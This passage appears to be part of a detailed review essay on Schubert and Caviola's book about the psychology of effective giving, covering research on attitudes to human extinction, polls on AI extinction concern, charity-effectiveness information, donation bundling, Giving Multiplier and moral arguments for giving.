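With the basic wording, roughly 80% of the British and American participants thought the first difference was greater, as Parfit believed most people would. Every other version raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, although the increase in the sterilization version was not statistically significant among Americans.

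Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the victims' immediate suffering and death, and overlook the long-term consequences of extinction. Responses to the added text support the second part of this explanation. In the book, Schubert and Caviola say they told participants to remember the long-term consequences, and describe this as "simply making" them salient. But the original text also said that humanity could have a long future, that it might recover if many people died, and that extinction would rule this out. Participants who saw the basic wording read none of this, and some may have assumed that civilization couldn't survive losing 80% of its people. The added text may therefore have corrected a factual assumption, or hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

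The sterilization results fit the explanation less well. If 80% of people become sterile, the rest can still have children, but if everyone does, humanity dies out with the present generation. Nobody dies in the catastrophe itself, so anyone who cares much about the long-term future should see a greater difference between 80% and 100% sterilization than between none and 80%. Yet 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans didn't. They may have been thinking of the grief of people who want children, or may not have cared much whether humanity continues.

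The zebra version is ambiguous as well. Schubert and colleagues chose it because they expected people to feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans. But people are used to thinking of wild animals in terms of conserving species, so participants may have applied a different standard to zebras.

The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in a different order, including a third of the Oxford students who saw the basic wording. The effects are still large when all British participants are counted: 19% said extinction was uniquely bad with the basic wording, 39% with the text on long-term consequences, and 67% with the very good future.

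The researchers also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. With the basic wording, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. That suggests the question measures something connected with what people do, although some of them had probably read Parfit.

### Why existential risk gets little attention

Schubert and Caviola use "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated in 2020 that the chance of one this century was 1 in 6. He thought the greatest risks came from new technologies such as advanced artificial intelligence and engineered viruses. In a 2023 survey of 80 specialists, the median estimate for extinction alone was 6%.

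People spend little on reducing this risk, considering how high it may be. Schubert and Caviola attribute this mainly to low salience. Television can show a famine on another continent, but it can't show footage of future generations. The 2019 experiments support this explanation, but the added text also supplied an argument, so salience may not account for the whole effect.

Schubert and Caviola also point to impatience. People prefer a smaller sum now to a slightly larger one later, and many prefer public spending today to saving for later generations. Economists express this as a discount rate. At 3% a year, a benefit today is worth as much as one about 370 times larger in 200 years. But someone who is impatient about her own money doesn't necessarily think that a life in 200 years matters less than a life now. Voters who resist a carbon tax may just dislike paying for something they won't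 live to enjoy.

Another possible explanation is the person-affecting view, which holds that an act is good only if it is good for particular people. On this view, adding happy people to the world is morally neutral, and extinction is bad mainly because it kills those already alive. Caviola and three colleagues asked laypeople whether adding a happy person makes the world better, and on average they said it does. Schubert and Caviola conclude that most people don't hold the person-affecting view and that it is probably not a main cause of the neglect.

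This conclusion may be hasty. When Schubert and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint of 4. Many people therefore seem to see little or no value in adding happy people to the world, and the thought of billions of deaths could easily outweigh such a weak intuition. The view's popularity also doesn't establish whether it is true.

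People may also doubt that anyone can improve the distant future. Philosophers call this worry cluelessness, because nobody can foresee most of an act's effects over centuries. Schubert and Caviola reply that preventing extinction is a partial exception. Extinction would certainly end humanity's prospects, so lowering its probability has at least one foreseeable long-term effect. That is a good answer if someone knows how to lower the probability, but a well-meant policy can also raise it.

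Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, argue that such mistakes are likely because it is easier to do harm than good, so accidents and side effects tend to be harmful. They also doubt that longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well is a top moral priority, will gain lasting support while people remain partial to themselves and those near them. Schubert and Caviola describe the same partiality, which Persson and Savulescu expect to persist unless human moral dispositions improve.

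Other critics reject the premise that humanity's survival would be good. If future lives contain more misery than happiness, the huge number of future people makes survival, rather than extinction, a disaster. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion by giving suffering extra weight. Suppose an average future life contains ten units of happiness and three of suffering. If both count equally, the life is worth living, but if suffering counts four times as much, the life's value is 10 − 12 = −2. Schubert and Caviola mention these objections without trying to refute them. Laypeople seem to accept that the quality of the future matters, since those in the 2019 study who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse.

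*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, describes the political objection that concern for hypothetical people draws attention away from catastrophes already affecting marginalised and indigenous peoples. It also cites the worry that governments could use the high stakes of extinction to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule.

### Public attitudes since the book

The most direct later test is *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed Americans and Chinese people between 2022 and 2024. About two thirds of each sample said extinction within a century would be bad. The median estimate of its probability was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. Of the Americans who answered the question, 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. Hopelessness therefore explains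 little of the neglect, though people may still doubt that anyone knows which measures would work.

People judge causes, like charities, differently when they see the alternatives. Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's "very highest priority". But when another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

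The first group also said how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved top priority. For 71% of them, that threshold was higher than their own estimate of the risk. So at least a third of the group must have said that extinction should come first even though they put the risk below their own threshold.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. To make the stakes of extinction clearer, they had some participants first consider a risk to a city of one million people. These participants' median threshold was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others, but they didn't prioritise extinction over issues such as healthcare any more than the others did. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value didn't raise its priority either. The researchers suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed. Yet on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour reducing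 extinction risk, the control groups in these two experiments averaged 0.54 and −0.68. The experiments used different participants and slightly different questions, but a gap that large suggests that stated priorities are unstable.

These findings don't fit neatly with presentism. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million deaths in expectation, even without counting the future generations that would never exist. Someone who cared only about people alive now, and believed her own estimate, would have good reason to rank preventing extinction above law and order. Scope neglect may explain the low ranking better, or people may not believe the probabilities they give in surveys.

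Polls on artificial intelligence show a similar gap between belief and priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's survey of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as a top-two issue. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because voters can worry about an issue without ranking it in their top two. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives, which is close to Schubert and Caviola's point about salience.

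AI also ranked low in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and AI (16%). Ord instead puts engineered viruses and AI at the top. People may name the dangers they have heard about for longest.

Concern that AI threatens human survival has grown since the book's publication, at least among some Americans. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though the milder wording may explain part of the difference. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these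 slowed development, so people may back measures against a risk they don't rank first.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Evolution can't explain a change this fast, or one confined to one side of politics, but news coverage and party politics might. None of these polls asked whether people feared for themselves or for later generations, so growing concern about AI doesn't show that presentism has weakened.

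Hearing the case for concern can raise people's estimates further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. But the audience had chosen to come, the study had no comparison group, and 93% already thought reducing the risk should be a global priority.

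## What makes people help more effectively

### Information and recommendations

The simplest remedy that Schubert and Caviola discuss is to tell donors which charities do the most good. With Nemirow, they asked 167 people which charity in the world they would give $1,000 to. None named a charity that experts rank among the most effective. Another 207 people first read a short paragraph explaining that some charities are far more effective than others, with a link to GiveWell's list of top charities. Of these, 84 (41%) chose a top charity, though they didn't have to open the link.

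The first result suggests that hardly anyone knows these charities. The second probably overstates how many donors would switch, because the money was imaginary and the text pointed to a particular list. In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) had participants name their favourite charity first, and carried out one randomly chosen person's decision with real money. Only 18% preferred the effective charity, even after reading that it was about 100 times more effective than a typical one.

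Facts about impact have done little to increase donations. In *The Effect of Effectiveness*, Karlan and Wood tested fundraising letters from the charity Freedom from Hunger, some of which described scientific evidence that its programme worked. The evidence made no overall difference to whether people gave or how much. People who had previously given large amounts gave more, but those who had given small amounts gave less. In his notes, *Previous experimental evidence (ours and others)*, David Reinstein points out two weaknesses in the test: the letters with evidence left out some of the other letters' emotional content, and they didn't say how much good a dollar would do.

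Schubert and Caviola reply that such studies ask whether information raises total donations, while theirs ask whether it redirects money that people would give anyway. That is a fair reply to Karlan and Wood, whose letters each came from a single charity, so donors had no better one to switch to. Two experiments that did offer a choice support it:

- Nonprofit Quarterly's *Outsourcing cost of impact data could mean 13 percent more bang* describes one in which some participants got impact data at someone else's expense. They chose better charities, which raised the average impact of donations by about 13%, and total spending didn't change.
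- In *Searching to avoid regret in charitable giving*, people who knew they would see charity rankings after donating did more research beforehand. They gave to better-ranked charities, and gave no less.

A gain of 13% is still small if the best charities do 100 times more good than average ones. Caviola and Greene also cite research in which information about effectiveness reduced giving. A donor who moves to a charity ten times as effective would have to cut her gift by more than 90% to do less good than before. But if she stays with her old charity and gives less because of the information, she does less good than she would have without it.

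Schubert and Caviola see a particular advantage in recommending specific charities. A donor may believe that overhead is waste, that disasters should come first and that she should help people close to home. Any one of these beliefs can keep her from giving to a top charity, so correcting two of them may not be enough. She can follow a recommendation without changing any of them, provided she trusts whoever makes it.

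The main example is GiveWell, which two hedge fund employees founded in 2007 after looking for somewhere to give their own money. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell raised $616 million in 2025, 49% more than in 2024. That is about 0.1% of what Americans give to charity. Most of the growth came from returning donors, who gave 77% more, so GiveWell seems better at keeping donors than at reaching new ones.

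### Bundling a favourite charity with an effective one

Many donors care about effectiveness but care more about supporting a charity they love. Caviola and Greene tried to satisfy both preferences with donation bundling, which offers donors a split between their favourite charity and a highly effective one. Their main experiment had 895 American participants, who could keep $100 or donate some or all of it. The effective charity was Deworm the World, which treats children for parasitic worms.

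| Options | All to favourite | Even split | All to effective charity | Average gift to effective charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One charity or the other | 82.3% | – | 17.7% | $8.23 |
| The same, plus an even split | 45.6% | 51.6% | 2.7% | $14.51 |

The effective charity received 76% more when people could split their donations between it and their favourite charity. Total giving didn't differ between the groups, so the extra money came from donations that would otherwise have gone to the favourites.

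Some people who would otherwise have given everything to the effective charity also chose the split, and the share giving everything to that charity fell from 17.7% to 2.7%. Bundling therefore helps most when few people would choose the effective charity outright. When Caviola and Greene ran the experiment in India, 42.1% chose the effective charity when no split was offered, and offering the split didn't raise donations to it.

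Splitting a donation between a favourite charity and a highly effective one appeals to people partly because the second charity is effective. In another experiment, participants chose between three bundles, each containing their favourite charity and a second one, which was described as highly effective, described as popular, or given no special description. 56% chose the bundle with the highly effective charity.

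Caviola and Greene also varied the favourite's share of the bundle. When the favourite got only 10%, 31% of participants chose the bundle over giving everything to their favourite. This rose to 46% when the favourite got 40%, 59% when it got 60%, and 64% when it got 90%. Raising the favourite's share from 10% to 40% thus increased acceptance by 15 percentage points, while raising it from 60% to 90% added only 5. Many donors care less about giving their favourite more once it has a decent share, but about a third wouldn't divert even a tenth of their gift.

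Participants may also have split their donations to look balanced. In a separate study, people rated donors who split as warmer than those who gave only to the effective charity, and as more competent than those who gave only to their favourite. Caviola and Greene accept that concern for reputation probably plays a part. If it also does outside the laboratory, bundling would be easier to promote.

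### Matching funds and Giving Multiplier

Donors can already split their gifts this way, but few think of it. Caviola and Greene therefore added an incentive. In an experiment with 421 people, they topped up a gift by 5% if it all went to the donor's favourite charity, 25% if the donor split it evenly and 50% if it all went to the effective charity. The average gift to the effective charity rose from $17.77 to $27.47, a gain of $9.70, while the top-ups cost $3.73 per donor. Each dollar of top-up thus brought in $2.60 for the effective charity.

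That figure is imprecise because gifts varied so much. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true return could plausibly be anything from just over $1 to about $4. The calculation also ignores what the favourite charities lost. Even if the whole $9.70 came from them, paying for top-ups would still do more good than giving $3.73 directly, as long as the effective charity does at least 1.6 times as much good per dollar as the favourites.

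An earlier field experiment seems to count against varying the matching rate. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Karlan and List wrote to more than 50,000 previous donors to one organisation. A matching offer raised donations, but offering $2 or $3 per dollar worked no better than offering $1. But donors in Caviola and Greene's experiment saw all the rates together, so they could tell which choice would earn a larger match.

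The matching money can come from other donors, which Caviola and Greene call micromatching. Donors who care mainly about effectiveness pay for top-ups, which encourage people who care mainly about their favourite charities to give to effective ones too. In November 2020 Caviola and Greene launched Giving Multiplier, a website that uses micromatching. Visitors choose any registered American charity and one from a short list of recommended charities, then use a slider to give between 10% and 100% of their donation to the recommended one. In 2024 the top-up ranged from 8% to 80%.

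By January 2024 Giving Multiplier had raised $3 million from about 3,400 donors, including more than $1.8 million for the recommended charities. The team estimated from donor surveys that nearly $1.6 million of this wouldn't otherwise have gone to effective charities. According to the site, the total had reached $6.07 million from 15,322 donations by mid-June 2026, including $3.87 million for the recommended charities.

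| Year | Donations | Total given | Share to recommended charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,864 | $1.22 million | 65% |
| 2022 | 2,557 | $0.81 million | 54% |
| 2023 | 1,796 | $0.64 million | 59% |
| 2024 | 1,942 | $1.00 million | 71% |
| 2025 | 3,543 | $1.80 million | 63% |

So the site has recovered from a two-year decline, but in 2025 it handled only about 0.3% as much money as GiveWell raised.

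Schubert and Caviola call the matching system self-sustaining because 38% of donors put some or all of their effective gift into the matching fund. In the first 14 months, the average donation added $185 to the fund and used $49 of it, but the median contribution was zero, so a minority of donors paid for everyone's matches. The organisation has also received grants from Effective Altruism Funds, Founders Pledge and Meta-Charity Funders, according to EA Forum's *Giving Multiplier*. Donors may therefore be funding the matches but not the full cost of running the site.

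Caviola and Greene acknowledge that the website is not a controlled experiment. Many visitors came after hearing about it on podcasts or reading articles about effective giving. The median visitor gave 60% of their donation to the effective charity, compared with 25% among experimental participants who could divide their money freely but got no top-ups. The top-ups explain some of this difference, but visitors were probably also more sympathetic to effective giving from the start.

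### People who already lean towards effective altruism

If some people are sympathetic from the start, advocates could look for them first. With David Althaus and Joshua Lewis, Schubert and Caviola asked 534 Americans about more than 100 statements on helping others. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together statements people tend to answer alike, and identified two traits:

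- **Expansive altruism** is willingness to help others, near or distant, at a cost to oneself. One statement measuring it is that people in wealthy countries should donate a substantial part of their income.
- **Effectiveness-focus** is willingness to choose the most effective way of helping, even when another way is more appealing. One statement measuring it is that it would be right not to help one person if that made it possible to help more people.

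Each scale has six statements, and a person's score is their average agreement with them, from 1 to 7. Americans averaged 4.4 on both scales. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other, and few people score high on both.

| Group | At least 5 on both scales | At least 6 on both scales |
|---|---|---|
| American public | 14.0% | 3.0% |
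| 938 New York University students | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| 226 self-described effective altruists | 81% | 33% |

The low correlation helps explain why many generous people dislike effective altruism. It is less clear that the scales can find future members. Their statements come close to restating the movement's ideas, so people who agree with them unsurprisingly like a text about effective altruism. The scales predict behaviour less well. Among the students, expansive altruism correlated at 0.30 with stated interest in learning more, but at only 0.11 with donating their $20 payment to GiveWell. In the American sample, effectiveness-focus didn't predict willingness to sign up for a newsletter or donate to effective charities.

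After a brief introduction, 25% of the students agreed with the movement's key ideas, although only 7.4% showed that they understood what effective altruism was. Schubert and Caviola treat this as a preliminary sign of how large the movement could become. But the survey took place in April 2022, several months before FTX collapsed.

### Empathy, reasoning and loyalty

The book's subtitle is *The Clash Between Impact and Intuition*, and two later papers bear on whether feeling and impact conflict. Both compared 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 demographically similar members of the public. The effective altruists reported giving 15.6% of their income to charity, the organ donors 10.5% and the members of the public 3.7%.

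In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) compared the moral values of effective altruists, organ donors and the public. Effective altruists and organ donors both cared about a wider range of beings than the public did and more strongly endorsed helping impartially. Across all three groups, people who put more weight on loyalty to family were less inclined towards impartial, effective helping, which fits the book's account. But people who valued loyalty to their group were more inclined towards such helping, which the researchers hadn't expected.

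In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) found that effective altruists generally did better on measures of reasoning ability and organ donors on measures of empathic ability. Each ability independently predicted more impartial and effective helping, and the two together often predicted it best. Organ donors were also more likely than effective altruists to give other people a larger sum rather than keep a smaller one.

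These results count against a general conflict between feeling and impact, since the more empathic people were also the more effective helpers. But empathy is a general capacity, and attachment to one particular cause could still conflict with impact. A donor who supports cancer research because her mother died of cancer may be highly empathic and still refuse to switch causes. The papers also report correlations, apparently in the same 360 people, so they can't establish that teaching empathy or reasoning would make anyone give differently.

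### Moral arguments

If only about 3% of people score high on both scales, recruiting them won't change how most people give. Schubert and Caviola therefore ask whether arguments can change people's values.

Arguments can make people give more, at least shortly after reading them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest for short arguments in favour of giving and tested the five best on thousands of people, who could each donate up to $10. People who read no argument gave $2.58 on average, while the averages for the five arguments ranged from $3.32 to $3.98. The winning argument, by Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer, was that most parents would pay at least $25,000 to save their own child's sight, and that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as their own child's.

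In a British experiment by Ben Grodeck and Philipp Schoenegger, reminding people that they were much richer than those in extreme poverty increased donations by 43–52%. Lindauer, Singer and colleagues compared a reasoned appeal with an emotional one about a single victim. Both raised donations, with no significant difference between them, and combining them added no significant gain.

These studies measure how much people give, not which charities they choose. Caviola and Schubert tested whether arguing that one should save more lives rather than fewer changes which charity people choose. Most participants accepted this principle for drowning children. They also accepted it for a choice between a malaria charity and a less effective HIV charity when the researchers spelled out what it implied. But they didn't apply it to later choices, such as between arthritis and cancer charities, when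 the researchers didn't mention it. The book describes this evidence as "somewhat more mixed", but the unpublished manuscript is more bluntly titled *Moral arguments for effective giving fail to change donation behavior*.

Longer teaching has produced one lasting result. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer assigned more than 1,000 philosophy students to a week on either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charity. Before the classes, both groups bought meat in 52% of their larger cafeteria purchases. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% among those who had studied meat and stayed the same among the others. A later study replicated this. The charity classes didn't turn students against luxury spending and may have made them more favorable to it. The meat classes also included footage from factory farms, so argument alone may not explain the drop in meat purchases.

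### From early adopters to a new norm

Schubert and Caviola concede that arguments alone are unlikely to persuade most people. They suggest that arguments could work indirectly, by persuading enthusiasts first. As the number of enthusiasts grows, more people have a friend or relative who gives effectively, which weakens the norm that people may give as they please. Some of those people then start giving effectively too, which puts pressure on others.

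Attitudes have spread this way before. American support for same-sex marriage rose from 40% in 2009 to two thirds in 2018, and approval of interracial marriage rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Schubert and Caviola recognise that those campaigners could point to visible injustice nearby, while effective altruists mostly help distant people, animals and future generations. Approving of someone else's marriage also involves little sacrifice, whereas effective giving requires donors to take money away from charities they love. And we can't learn how often small movements stay small by looking only at successful ones.

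The small number of effective altruists is another difficulty. Even if everyone in the top 3% joined and they were spread evenly through society, someone with 20 close friends and relatives would have an average of 0.6 effective altruists among them, which is hardly enough to change what she sees as normal. In practice members cluster, so a few people would know many and most would know none. This may help enthusiasts keep their commitments, but it makes it harder for a norm to reach outsiders.

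Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, is the clearest attempt to build such a norm. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* reports a community of about 20,000 donors and pledgers, who record more than $80 million in donations a year. The organization estimates that it produced $16 million in value for effective charities in 2025 at a cost of $2.3 million, or about $7 for every dollar spent. That would make it a good use of money even if effective giving never became a general norm.

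### Two budgets

Schubert and Caviola end with advice for readers who are already persuaded. They reject the idea that effective altruism means working constantly and giving nearly everything away. People who try that may burn out, and their example would put others off.

Schubert and Caviola recommend that donors keep two budgets. One goes to whatever does the most good, regardless of personal preference. The other is for everything else, including hobbies, family and a favourite charity. Donors should decide on the split deliberately, perhaps once a year, so that they don't have to debate every purchase. The book doesn't prescribe a percentage, though many effective altruists give 10% of their income. Time is harder to divide because a few hours of volunteering often achieve little, so Schubert and Caviola suggest looking for a satisfying job that does a lot of good. They also warn against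 lying or stealing for the greater good, because this would destroy trust and damage the movement. The bundling experiments suggest that many donors would accept two budgets, but they don't test whether the habit lasts or prevents burnout.

Separate budgets also help donors avoid what Schubert and Caviola call the half-measure fallacy. A donor torn between effectiveness and her favourite cause may decide to support the most effective charity within that cause. Suppose this charity does 10 times as much good as her original choice, and the best charity of all does 100 times as much. Giving everything to the best charity in her cause multiplies her impact by 10, while splitting the money equally between her original choice and the best charity of all multiplies it by (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 100) = 50.5.

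The advantage of an even split depends on how much better the best charity of all is than her original one. If it were only 14 times as good, near the 25th percentile of the experts' estimates, an even split would multiply her impact by 7.5, less than the half-measure would. She could instead give half to the best charity in her favourite cause and half to the best of all. That would multiply her impact by 55 in the book's example and by 12 if the best charity were only 14 times as good, more than the half-measure in both cases.
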